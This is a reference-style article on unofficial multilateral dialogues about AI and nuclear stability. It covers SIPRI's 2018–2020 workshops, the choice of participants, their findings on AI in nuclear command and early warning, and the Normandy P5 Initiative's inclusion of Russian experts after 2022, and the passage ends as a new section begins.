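# Unofficial multilateral talks on AI and nuclear stability, including Russian experts

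## What unofficial nuclear dialogues are and why they took up AI

Unofficial dialogues on artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear stability are meetings at which experts from rival nuclear-armed states discuss how AI could raise or lower the risk of nuclear war. Research institutes and non-governmental groups organise them. Most participants are scholars, scientists, former diplomats or retired officers, and serving officials sometimes attend in a private capacity. Many meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who attended.

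The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) held some of the earliest meetings, in a two-year project that ended in 2020. Other convenors (the organisations that invite the participants and set the agenda) include the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), the British think tank BASIC, and the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, working with an Indian think tank, the Strategic Foresight Group. Meetings have also been convened by the European Leadership Network, a London-based group of former ministers, officials and experts, and by the Pugwash Conferences, a scientists' organisation that dates from the Cold War.

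Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that Russia and the United States together hold about 83 per cent of the usable warheads. Any discussion of nuclear risk without Russian experts is therefore badly incomplete.

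### Official and unofficial tracks

Practitioners sort diplomacy into "tracks". Track 1 is official diplomacy between governments, conducted by heads of state, diplomats and other authorised representatives. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) defines a track 1.5 dialogue as one that mixes non-governmental experts with officials who take part in an unofficial capacity. In a track 2 dialogue, no government takes part. The US diplomat Joseph Montville coined the term "track two diplomacy" in 1981, although the practice is older. The categories are not always distinct. A scholar may come with something close to instructions from a government, and some writers count that as track 1.5 too.

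Diplomats speak for their governments, so a remark about when a government might launch a missile can be taken as a statement of policy. Most diplomats therefore keep to agreed positions. According to USIP staff, an official in a private meeting can go beyond the talking points and try out an idea before it enters the policy process. Non-officials usually know their government's position but do not have to defend it, and talk can be freer still when no official is present. People who keep meeting for years may come to trust each other, and they can continue to meet when their governments have stopped talking.

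The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a US non-profit organisation, gives two examples of nuclear dialogues. From 2004 to 2019, a track 1.5 dialogue brought Chinese and American think-tank experts and retired officials together with serving officials and military officers. In NTI's track 2 dialogue, US and Russian specialists discuss cyber threats to nuclear weapons and related systems. This dialogue grew out of a 2018 report and is closely related to the talks on AI.

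No one at such a meeting can commit a government to anything. The 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization grew out of track 2 discussions, but finishing them took official negotiations. Staff at USIP say unofficial dialogues succeed most when they have some connection to formal policy, so somebody has to take the ideas to people with authority. USIP and NTI both work in this field, so they describe what the method can do as practitioners, and neither offers a measure of how often it works.

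The best-known precedent is the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others signed a manifesto calling on scientists of all political persuasions to discuss the danger of thermonuclear weapons. The first meeting took place in 1957 in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, and scientists from both sides of the Iron Curtain met at least once a year from then on. According to *Dialogue Across Divides* (Christiansen and Simonen, 2025), participants relied on a common scientific language to get around political divisions and had plenty of free time for walks and conversation. Most also had some access to policymakers at home, often as advisers. By this account the meetings helped prepare the ground for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 and several later agreements. In 1995 Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize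 with its co-founder, the physicist Joseph Rotblat. Christiansen and Simonen, who both hold positions in Pugwash, concede that success in track 2 diplomacy is hard to measure, and the conferences were at most one of many causes of these treaties.

### A few minutes to judge a warning

When a satellite detects what looks like a missile launch from an enemy's territory, duty officers check the signal. This uses up part of the roughly half an hour an intercontinental missile needs to reach its target. The country's leader then has minutes to decide whether the attack is real and how to respond.

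Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) means the systems that warn of an attack, inform the leader and transmit the leader's orders to the forces. Governments keep the details secret and do not all include the same systems in the term. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) note in a SIPRI report, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, that in China the term refers mainly to software and applications for command and control. The US definition covers a wider infrastructure for situational awareness, planning, decision making and the direction of forces. A Chinese and an American expert could therefore agree to restrict AI in NC3 but be thinking of different systems.

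A state with a second-strike capability can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate, for instance from submarines at sea, so its leader can wait longer and has less reason to act on an uncertain signal. A leader who doubts that enough weapons would survive has a reason to launch on warning, which means firing before the incoming missiles land. SIPRI estimates that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads were on high alert on ballistic missiles in January 2026, most of them Russian or American.

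These pressures bear on strategic stability, a term with many definitions. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), the final report of SIPRI's first project on the subject, uses a narrow definition with two parts. Crisis stability exists when no state has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, and arms race stability exists when no state has an incentive to build up its nuclear force. Launch on warning weakens crisis stability because it leaves little time to find an error.

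Such an error occurred in 1983, when Oko, the Soviet Union's partly automated early-warning system, malfunctioned and indicated that US intercontinental missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm to be false. Su and colleagues cite the incident to illustrate what can happen when states rely on immature or insufficiently tested systems. It is good evidence for that, and for the value of having a sceptical person assess warnings before they reach the leader. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Oko long predates today's methods and a single case does not show how often an officer in Petrov's position would have made the same judgement.

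An alarm without an attack is a false positive. Military planners also worry about false negatives, which are real attacks that the system misses, such as a strike by fast or stealthy missiles. Su and colleagues warn that the fear of false negatives can push states to automate more, and sooner.

### What AI changes

Artificial intelligence is a loose term for computing techniques that solve problems previously solvable only by human thought. Armed forces have used some forms of it since the 1960s. In older, rule-based software, programmers write the instructions by hand. For example, a simple warning program might sound an alarm whenever a sensor registers a flash above a certain brightness. If the alarm is false, an engineer can look up the rule that produced it.

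In machine learning, by contrast, engineers give the program a very large number of examples, and the program extracts statistical relationships from them, so nobody has to write out what distinguishes a missile's exhaust from a reflection. The method is very good at recognising patterns. But Boulanin and colleagues explain that designers can see what goes into the system and what comes out, yet find it hard to understand the computation in between. They also find it hard to predict how the system will handle data unlike its training examples. In one experiment from the mid-2010s, researchers altered images in ways no human eye would notice and caused a program to mislabel them completely. In another, image software identified familiar objects, with more than 99 per cent confidence, in patterns that were meaningless to people.

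Image recognition has improved a great deal since then. But there have been very few nuclear crises to use as examples for early warning, a further problem that better software does not remove. Su and colleagues describe this shortage of data as a common concern.

They identify three places where AI could enter nuclear command, control and communications (NC3): strategic warning, targeting, and decision support. A serious argument in favour is that a program that sorts through sensor data faster than people can might detect an attack sooner and leave the leader more time to think. The difficulty is whether the leader could trust the result. Governments have spoken in favour of human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but they have not settled what "human control" means.

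AI in conventional forces is a separate worry because conventional weapons can also threaten a nuclear arsenal. If one state develops drones and sensors that use AI to find submarines or mobile missile launchers, or conventional missiles that could disable an opponent's command centres, the opponent may conclude that its second-strike capability is in danger. It could then build more nuclear weapons or adopt launch on warning, which would give its leader less time to recognise a false alarm in the next crisis. A ban on AI inside nuclear command systems would not remove this risk.

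Boulanin and colleagues add that the new technology need not work, or even exist yet, for this to happen, because fear of a rival's investment may be enough. They also describe the reverse case, in which a weaker state restores the balance by using AI to improve its forces. Writing in 2020, they found it hard to imagine AI alone as the decisive trigger for nuclear use, and thought that geopolitical tension, lack of communication and poor signalling of intentions would matter at least as much. AI has advanced enormously since, but their point about communication still supports the case for talks, because rivals can correct misread intentions by talking to each other.

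Unofficial groups took up the subject at the end of the 2010s for several reasons. Machine learning had produced striking results, and between 2017 and early 2018 at least 17 countries announced national AI strategies or policies. Governments were already discussing autonomous weapons under the 1981 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, but those discussions dealt with humanitarian risks in armed conflict, and the wider effects on nuclear deterrence fell outside the treaty's scope. The research literature was small and mostly by Western authors. SIPRI responded by holding regional workshops, on the hypothesis that AI would affect nuclear risk differently in each region.

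### The official setting

Official arms control has since weakened further. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that Vladimir Putin had offered the previous September to keep to the treaty's central limits for another year, and that the United States never formally replied. Russia said it would keep observing the limits as long as the United States did. The US government wants wider talks that include China, but China says the two largest nuclear powers must make cuts first. The Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle* reports that a Chinese official said China has "no interest" in the strategic stability talks the United States proposes, and that Russia's deputy foreign minister said the conditions for a strategic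 dialogue are lacking.

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States (the P5) have an official forum, the P5 process. It began with a conference in London in September 2009, whose joint statement appears in *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament* (2026). Russian and Chinese chairs convened meetings in Riyadh, Geneva and Dubai in 2024, and the United Kingdom took over as chair in September 2025. The four other nuclear-armed states do not belong to it.

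In the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), Sahil Shah describes the P5 process as a consultative forum that was never meant for negotiation. He writes that the war in Ukraine caused a major rupture in it and that, as of April 2026, its members had no structured discussion of AI. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) records that the five governments last agreed on a joint statement in 2022.

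The presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no time frame and announced no arms control talks, according to a Reuters report in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Eight days earlier, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) reported second-hand that the three governments were discussing a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals. Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, pointed out in the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that all three countries already had a dialogue on nuclear matters in the P5 process, which had produced no tangible results on arms control or disarmament.

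### SIPRI's AI workshops and related nuclear dialogues, 2018–2026

SIPRI's entries carry the date by which it had published the resulting papers or report; the meetings themselves came earlier.

| Date | Convenor | Place or form | Countries or region | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From about 2018 | NTI | Track 2 series | Russia, United States | Cyber threats to nuclear weapons |
| By May 2019 | SIPRI | Stockholm | Euro-Atlantic region | AI and strategic stability |
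| By October 2019 | SIPRI | Beijing | East Asia | AI and strategic stability |
| By April 2020 | SIPRI | Colombo | South Asia | AI and strategic stability |
| By June 2020 | SIPRI | New York | Several regions | AI and strategic stability |
| By October 2025 | SIPRI | Workshops with German government funding | Nuclear-armed states in general | Governance of AI in nuclear and related weapons |
| 2025–2026 | P5 process under its British chair | Young Professionals Network | P5 | New ideas from younger experts |

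## Deciding which countries and experts to invite

A convenor usually has money for a few meetings and room for thirty or forty people at each. The participants' countries determine which conflicts they can discuss from first-hand knowledge, and their professions determine how well they can judge the technology. SIPRI had to choose both in 2018, when it began its two-year project on strategic stability, machine learning and autonomy (a machine's ability to carry out tasks without human input). The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a US foundation, paid for the project. SIPRI published the countries represented at each workshop and many of the papers, so readers can see what it chose and what followed.

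### SIPRI's four workshops

SIPRI held three regional workshops and then one that covered all three regions. Essays from the regional workshops fill three volumes, all titled *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*. Boulanin (2019) edited the Euro-Atlantic volume, Saalman (2019) the East Asian one and Topychkanov (2020) the South Asian one.

According to Boulanin, SIPRI wanted to make both AI and nuclear specialists aware of how AI might affect nuclear weapons and doctrines. It also wanted to test its hypothesis about regional differences and to have experts from different parts of the world compare their views.

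The series began in Stockholm in May 2018. SIPRI mainly sought the views of Europeans, Russians and North Americans, but it also invited people from China, India, Israel and Pakistan. Participants heard panel discussions and then split into small groups to analyse the risks military AI could pose and ways to reduce them.

SIPRI partnered with the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Chinese state think tank, for the Beijing workshop in September 2018. SIPRI reported that more than 35 experts from seven countries took part. They worked through scenarios ranging from the South China Sea to the Korean Peninsula, according to the EastWest Institute's *Saalman and McConnell on Emerging Technologies and Nuclear Risk in Beijing*.

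The Pathfinder Foundation, a Sri Lankan think tank, co-hosted the February 2019 workshop in Colombo, which focused on South Asia and the Indian Ocean. On the workshop's second day, Indian aircraft struck a site inside Pakistan in response to a suicide bombing that had killed 40 people in Indian-administered Kashmir.

The last workshop took place in New York in May 2019 with the EastWest Institute, a US think tank. More than 25 experts from eleven countries attended (SIPRI, 2019). They compared the three regions and ended with a long session on confidence-building measures, steps such as notifications or hotlines that reduce misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Pavel Podvig (2019), a Russian specialist on nuclear forces, gave a talk titled *Nuclear command and control and AI*.

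| Workshop | Dates | Participants | Nuclear-armed states represented | Others represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 22–23 May 2018 | Over 35 | China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | Germany, Ireland, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland |
| Beijing | 6–7 September 2018 | Over 35 | China, India, Pakistan, Russia, United States | Japan, South Korea |
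| Colombo | 25–26 February 2019 | Over 30 | China, India, Pakistan, Russia, United States | South Korea, Sri Lanka, Taiwan, European Union |
| New York | 8–9 May 2019 | Over 25 | China, France, India, Pakistan, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Turkey |

Experts from China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States attended every workshop, so the "regional" label referred more to a workshop's agenda than to who attended. The Stockholm meeting, on Europe and North America, included experts from more nuclear-armed states than the transregional meeting in New York.

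Experts also don't always work in their own country. Two of the 14 contributors to the Euro-Atlantic volume were Russian, and both worked outside Russia. Dimitri Scheftelowitsch was a computer scientist at a German university, and Petr Topychkanov had just moved to SIPRI from a research institute in Moscow. An expert who lives abroad may speak more freely than one who lives in Moscow, but probably has less access to Russian officials after the talks. Convenors who want both open discussion and access to officials need to consider where experts work as well as their nationality.

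### Why the regional meetings came first

SIPRI based its hypothesis about regional differences on local conditions. Boulanin and colleagues list the size and sophistication of the arsenals, how quickly each state adopts new technology, geography, political tension, whether the rivals are technologically equal, and how long they have had a settled strategic relationship. A single global meeting would have had two days to cover these conditions for three regions.

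Another danger was that one region's ideas would dominate. Nuclear deterrence theory grew largely out of the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. Boulanin found that the Euro-Atlantic contributors reached much the same conclusions whatever their nationality, and acknowledges that the cold war seemed to have shaped their thinking. He expected experts from East and South Asia to have different ideas about what keeps a nuclear relationship stable, because of their countries' history and geography.

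Concerns differed by region. Saalman writes that the recurring themes in Beijing were the unequal strength of the states and the difficulty of signalling intentions. Topychkanov notes that Indian writers object even to the term "South Asia" in this context, because it leaves out China, which they regard as the main nuclear threat to India. If a global meeting had been held first, participants might have treated such an objection as a minor detail.

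Participants also compared regions by considering what would happen if one state detected another's unmanned aircraft or underwater vehicle and mistook it for the start of an attack. Boulanin and colleagues report that the participants did not find escalation to nuclear war credible in South Asia at the time. India and Pakistan had few armed drones, and the exchange of air strikes in February 2019 had reportedly not changed the alert status of their nuclear weapons. Escalation also seemed unlikely between China and India or between China and the United States, partly because China and India had both promised not to use nuclear weapons first. The danger was clearer between Russia and the United States, which keep nuclear weapons on alert and whose relations were at their worst since the cold war.

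The people who made these judgements had been asked to think region by region, so they were likely to find differences. But they gave specific reasons that readers can check, and the one about drones no longer holds. The Asia-Pacific Leadership Network's *AI is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia* describes the rapid integration of AI into the conventional forces of both India and Pakistan.

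### Regional, five-power and all-nuclear-armed meetings

A regional meeting suits discussion of a particular crisis, such as a collision in the South China Sea, because it brings together the people most likely to know how each government would react. But nuclear rivalries cross regional boundaries. If the United States builds better missile defences, China may enlarge its arsenal, India may respond to China, and Pakistan to India. A meeting of Indians and Pakistanis alone would cover only the last step. SIPRI reduced this problem by inviting outsiders to every regional workshop, but it still needed three workshops, local partners for two of them, and a fourth meeting to combine the findings.

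Another option is to invite only experts from the P5 countries, as the Normandy P5 Initiative does. These countries own the great majority of the world's nuclear warheads. The NPT recognises all five as nuclear-weapon states and gives them common obligations, and the official P5 process is a natural recipient for the results. A small group can also meet often at modest cost. However, this format excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Participants can discuss how China and the United States might misread each other, but there is no Indian expert present to explain how India would interpret China's actions.

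In the Euro-Atlantic volume, Boulanin proposes that governments discuss AI and nuclear weapons at the NPT's review meetings. The same gap weakens this proposal, because India and Pakistan have never joined the treaty and so could not take part as parties.

Inviting all the nuclear-armed states makes sense when the talks concern a rule that would lose much of its value if one of them stayed out, such as a ban on letting a machine make launch decisions. It also lets participants trace how reactions spread from one region to the next. SIPRI returned to this approach in September 2025, when it brought diplomats and experts to Stockholm to discuss military AI and nuclear escalation. It reports that participants came from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states and worked through three scenarios. According to SIPRI's own lists, its fullest attendance was in Stockholm in 2018, when eight of the nine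 were represented.

Inviting people from more countries leaves each participant less time to speak. If 35 people have twelve hours of sessions over two days, each can speak for about 20 minutes. Participants from France and Pakistan, for example, may have no dispute to work on together, and the conversation can drift towards statements that everyone already accepts. Splitting into smaller groups helps, as it did in SIPRI's break-out sessions, but each participant then hears only part of the discussion.

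None of these formats automatically includes states without nuclear weapons, although such states can set off a nuclear crisis. Boulanin and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a US ally loses control of an underwater vehicle near Russia and fails to tell Washington. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) also warns that AI gives technologically limited states, including some without nuclear weapons, new ways to disrupt an adversary's forces or its nuclear command systems. SIPRI's decision to invite Japanese and South Koreans to the talks on East Asia therefore looks sound, since both countries are US allies and would be close to any fighting.

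### The gaps left by North Korea and Israel

SIPRI's lists show nobody from North Korea at any of the workshops. The section on North Korea in its final report had to rely on outside specialists and scarce public information. Participants often mentioned the country, and they tended to name it as an example of a state that might put unreliable AI into its warning systems, or turn to nuclear weapons because it could not compete in conventional ones. Boulanin and colleagues suggest that North Korea's government might be tempted to automate its nuclear command to deter an attack on its leaders.

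All of this is plausible, but nobody in the room knew enough about how North Korean officers and officials think to correct it. Experts from rival countries may also find it easy to agree about an absent state. Convenors can invite South Korean, Chinese and Russian specialists on North Korea, as SIPRI could in Beijing. These specialists can describe the country's weapons and public statements, but they cannot try out ideas on its government.

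Israel presents a different difficulty because its government neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Boulanin and colleagues give this as their reason for leaving Israel out of their survey of national programmes, which covers the eight states that have declared their weapons. An Israeli can therefore contribute as a scientist or a strategist, but would have trouble answering a question about Israel's own nuclear command. Israelis did take part in SIPRI's project, and one of them, Shahar Avin of the University of Cambridge, co-wrote a chapter on computer security for the Euro-Atlantic volume. However, the project left out an analysis of Israel's arsenal and did not hold a regional workshop for the Middle East.

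### Engineers, officers, diplomats and scholars

SIPRI's announcements describe a mixture of academic, diplomatic, legal, military and technical experts. The Stockholm discussion shows why the mixture mattered. Saalman, who helped to lead the workshop, summarised part of the discussion in the EastWest Institute's *Dr. Lora Saalman Joins SIPRI Workshop on Impact of Technologies* (2018). Participants observed that the unpredictability of "black box" systems, whose workings people cannot follow, might be useful against an enemy, but that commanders need to know what their own weapons will do.

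Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency makes a similar point in the Euro-Atlantic volume and adds that armed forces had no established way to test and certify such software. Without knowing this, a strategist might have assumed that a system is ready for use if it performs well in trials.

Participants then discussed Article 36 of an additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Some in Stockholm saw these reviews as a basis for future controls on AI. Others objected that the reviews do not cover decision-support software, which advises commanders but does not fire weapons. The objection was useful because advice to leaders is one of the main ways AI could influence nuclear use without controlling a weapon.

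Technical knowledge could also make a scenario seem less plausible. Participants discussed whether a government might launch a preventive nuclear strike because an AI system had predicted an enemy attack. A Russian expert questioned whether anyone could build such a system. Engineers would have even fewer examples to train it on than they have for early warning, because nobody has carried out a nuclear attack since 1945. They could use war games instead, but games reflect their designers' assumptions. According to Boulanin and colleagues, participants found it hard to believe that a government would trust such a prediction enough to start a nuclear war.

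Even specialists with matching assignments can understand the subject differently. For the Euro-Atlantic volume, Page Stoutland of NTI wrote about AI in US nuclear forces, concentrating on machine learning, while Topychkanov wrote about AI in Russian nuclear forces and concentrated on autonomy. Boulanin suggests that the two countries may approach the subject differently. If so, a convenor who invited only machine-learning specialists would miss part of what concerns Russia.

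Industry representation was the weak point. In the Euro-Atlantic volume, Anja Kaspersen and Chris King, both of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, argue that companies have an essential role because they create much of the technology. Yet SIPRI's announcements do not mention company representatives as a group, and none of the volume's 14 contributors listed a company as an employer. Some of the "technical experts" at the workshops may have come from industry, but the published record does not identify them.

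### What participants said and what SIPRI concluded

The essays in the three volumes are signed, so readers know who holds which view. Five SIPRI researchers from China, France, Russia, Sweden and the United States wrote the final report of June 2020, drawing on the workshops and their own study of eight national programmes. The report often describes what participants "seemed" to agree on, without naming them or saying how many agreed, and the researchers accept sole responsibility for its contents.

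Boulanin and colleagues openly disagree with their guests on some points. For example, they think it would be good for strategic stability if every nuclear-armed state promised not to use nuclear weapons first, but some participants, notably Russians and Americans, disagreed.

The report's three main findings on stability and risk are the researchers' own inferences. They concluded that AI could make nuclear relationships more or less stable, depending on the balance of forces. Where one state is already much stronger, AI may widen its lead and make the weaker state fear losing its ability to retaliate. Where two states are roughly equal, better information may make both more confident that they could manage a crisis, and they may find it easier to accept that each is vulnerable to the other. But a weaker state could also use AI to catch up, so it is hard to predict the effect on stability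 without knowing who will gain most from the technology, and governments had published very little about their plans for AI in nuclear forces.

The second finding was that fear of a rival's AI can do harm before the rival has deployed anything. This is especially likely with AI because software is hard to detect from outside. An observer can count missile silos in a satellite photograph, but a remotely piloted drone looks much like one that flies itself. A frightened government might enlarge its arsenal, rush into AI, abandon a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, raise the alert level of its nuclear forces or automate their launch. Participants in the workshops on East and South Asia discussed whether China or India might abandon its no-first-use promise. Some participants doubted that fear of AI would lead a state to raise its alert level without a serious political crisis as well.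 The reasoning behind the finding is strong, but it rests on how states have reacted to other technologies, such as missile defence, and the report gives no case in which AI by itself caused a change in nuclear posture.

The third finding, that AI alone was unlikely to cause nuclear use, is an informed opinion about an event that has never happened. Even if it is correct, AI could still be a substantial danger during a crisis between nuclear-armed states, which can create the tension and misread signals that the researchers had in mind. In SIPRI's *Recent advances in artificial intelligence contribute to nuclear risk*, Topychkanov warned against both overestimating the danger from AI and underestimating the risk of doing nothing.

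The Russian participants particularly affected the discussion of accidents. Several people at the Stockholm and New York workshops worried about a modern version of the 1983 false alarm, in which a warning system that uses machine learning reports an attack that is not happening. One Russian expert replied that such alarms "happen all the time" and that states with weapons on alert have learned to require confirmation from several separate systems. Others answered that some states might lack the money or the will to build in such safeguards. Outsiders cannot check the Russian expert's claim because the procedures are secret, but the other participants might not have heard it if no Russians had been there.

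### A treaty, and how to check it

Most participants seemed to think it was too early for a new treaty, because discussion of AI and nuclear weapons had only just begun and existing nuclear agreements were already in trouble. Participants also largely accepted that limiting the number or type of weapons, the usual method of arms control, would not work for military AI in general, because the technology has so many uses and changes so quickly.

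Fully automating nuclear command and control was the one use of AI that made all the participants uncomfortable. They said it would be morally wrong and would greatly increase the risk of an unintended nuclear war. Boulanin and colleagues went further and suggested that governments could prohibit fully automated nuclear command in international law while remaining free to use AI for other military purposes.

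Such a ban would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count and measure missiles, but to find out whether a command system has an automatic mode, they would have to examine its code. No government is likely to show foreigners the software that controls its nuclear weapons, and an inspection would probably also reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. Even if a government allowed one, the inspectors would learn only what the software did that day, and an engineer could change it the following week.

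Boulanin and colleagues therefore accept that a ban might have no verification system, as with the 1972 Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention. It would still set a clear standard, which officials could cite when arguing against automation within their government. But it would offer little reassurance to a state that already suspected its rival of cheating, which is the state most likely to want a guarantee.

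Because of these difficulties, the researchers recommended four steps, which governments could take in order or at the same time:

1. Agree on a common vocabulary and a realistic picture of the risks, with academics, companies and civil society taking part.
2. Publish more about military AI, including how it fits into plans for new nuclear forces and what limits apply to it.
3. Work together on shared problems, such as how to test whether a machine-learning system is safe.
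4. Agree on specific limits and safeguards. Besides a ban on fully automated command, these could include thorough testing, warning systems with more than one type of sensor and algorithm, and checks by trained people.

Only the last step needs a formal agreement, so the others were more realistic in 2020. But with those steps, a government can publish a reassuring policy and do something else. The report also implies that the participants would change as the work advances. Scholars can raise awareness in track 2 talks, officials and experts can turn the results into policy ideas in track 1.5 talks, and governments then have to negotiate.

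### What has changed since 2020

Some of the report's technical judgements are now out of date. Outside their nuclear systems, armed forces have adopted AI much faster than Boulanin and colleagues expected. They thought the latest advances in machine learning would take many years, perhaps decades, to become military capabilities. General-purpose models now handle a very wide range of tasks, whereas the report described the AI of its day as "narrow", able to work reliably only on the task it was designed for. People with no technical training can now make a convincing fake video of a leader or a military incident, which participants in 2020 thought would take considerable expertise and data.

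Concern has accordingly shifted to AI outside nuclear weapon systems. SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) describes how such AI could shorten the time for decisions, how a recommendation that nobody can explain could push a leader towards action, and how autonomous weapons could threaten a rival's means of retaliation. In India, Manpreet Sethi (2026) writes that military uses of AI have already raised fears that one side could strike without facing retaliation. Her assessment fits the 2020 finding about the harm beliefs can do, but it does not show that any government has changed its plans.

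In *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) found that no governance framework deals specifically with AI in nuclear systems. They want future talks to go beyond the phrase "human in the loop" and settle how far and in what ways states may integrate AI. Such talks need people who know how commanders use these systems and people who know how the models behave. Companies build the most capable general-purpose models, so the case for inviting their engineers is much stronger than it was in 2018.

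## Keeping Russian experts in the talks after the invasion of Ukraine

Russians attended all four workshops in SIPRI's first project. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, convenors found it harder to bring Russians to such meetings and to justify inviting them. The Normandy P5 Initiative, a series of unofficial talks among experts from the P5 countries, held its first roundtable later in 2022 without Russians and included them in 2023.

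### Attendance at the Normandy P5 Initiative

The initiative grew out of the Normandy Manifesto for World Peace, which six public figures, four of them Nobel Peace Prize winners, issued in Caen on 4 June 2019. According to *New Existential Risks to Human Civilization* (2023), they called for saving humankind from weapons of mass destruction and warned that people might gradually surrender control of deadly weapons to machines. Three organisations convened the talks: the Strategic Foresight Group, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) and Normandy for Peace, a programme of Normandy's regional government.

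The regular funders were the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a Californian charity. The Swiss foreign ministry and the Normandy region occasionally gave extra support. The Future of Life Institute and the Strategic Foresight Group also wrote a policy paper based on the talks, *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), which therefore contains a funder's proposals as well as the experts' ideas.

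The convenors planned the first roundtable for 2021, but Covid and then the war in Ukraine delayed it. Meanwhile, they spoke to the P5 countries' disarmament ambassadors in Geneva in June and August 2022. Andrey Belousov represented Russia. On 1 August, at the NPT review conference, France, the United Kingdom and the United States issued a joint statement condemning Russia's attack, and China condemned the United States in its own speech. Even so, all five diplomats told the convenors that the official P5 dialogue should resume when politics allowed, according to the Strategic Foresight Group's *Consultations with P5 Disarmament Ambassadors* (2022). The convenors expected officials to return first to general questions of doctrine and risk and leave new technologies until later. They saw this as a reason to start unofficial talks on technology at once.

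The first roundtable took place in Caen on 22 September 2022, with experts from China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on Global Security and Catastrophic Risks* (2022) calls them "P4 experts" and explains that the war "made it impossible to invite experts from Russia". GCSP's director, Thomas Greminger, told the meeting that the nuclear threat was real, and his first example was the Russian president's implicit threat to use nuclear weapons. The participants recommended reviving dialogue among all five countries, including Russia.

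Although inviting Russians to the Caen meeting was "impossible", GCSP was already inviting them to another dialogue. GCSP's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) describes a track 2 dialogue on European security that GCSP has run since May 2022 with the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German political foundation. Its participants come from the United States, Europe, Ukraine, Russia and other countries. The Caen meeting differed in that a French regional government hosted it, during a peace forum in the same city and a few months after the invasion. This may be why the convenors could not invite Russians, but they have not said so.

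Official contacts resumed before the initiative's Russian participants arrived. On 2 and 3 February 2023 the five governments sent experts to Dubai to discuss reducing the risk of nuclear war. Each delegation included people from the foreign ministry, the defence ministry and the armed forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Nuclear-Weapon States Meet in Dubai* (2023). Later that month Russia suspended its participation in New START.

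GCSP and the Strategic Foresight Group held their second roundtable in Geneva on 16 and 17 March 2023, with Swiss government support. This time arms control experts from all five countries attended in person. The convenors had again spoken to Belousov beforehand, as well as to his American counterpart, Bruce Turner. The Strategic Foresight Group's *P5 Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023) lists the measures the participants discussed: promises not to use nuclear weapons first, taking warheads off alert, notifying each other of missile launches, and reliable communication channels. They also paid particular attention to how AI and cyber technology could add to nuclear risk, for instance if early-warning systems were manipulated.

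Experts from all five countries met in Geneva again from 11 to 13 December 2023, according to the Strategic Foresight Group's *P5 Experts on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023). One session covered AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and went well enough that the convenors devoted the following year to the subject. They held an online meeting on 24 June 2024, which GCSP's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) summarises, and a fourth roundtable in Geneva that December.

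The evidence that Russians attended in December 2024 is good but indirect. The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* (2024) and the Future of Life Institute both state that the participants came "from the P5 countries". The group had described the Caen meeting as a meeting of four countries, so it would probably have mentioned Russia's absence in 2024 too. But neither organisation names a Russian participant or gives numbers for each country, and a single Russian would represent the country much less well than four or five would. The group's accounts of the two roundtables in 2023 also omit these details.

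The type of participant may also have changed. In the summer of 2024, GCSP described the initiative as a dialogue with non-government experts. The Future of Life Institute lists political leaders and military officials among the December participants. If any of them were still serving, the meeting was closer to a track 1.5 dialogue.

### Other talks that included Russians

Russians took part in a fair number of other nuclear and security dialogues after the invasion, but few of these dealt with AI.

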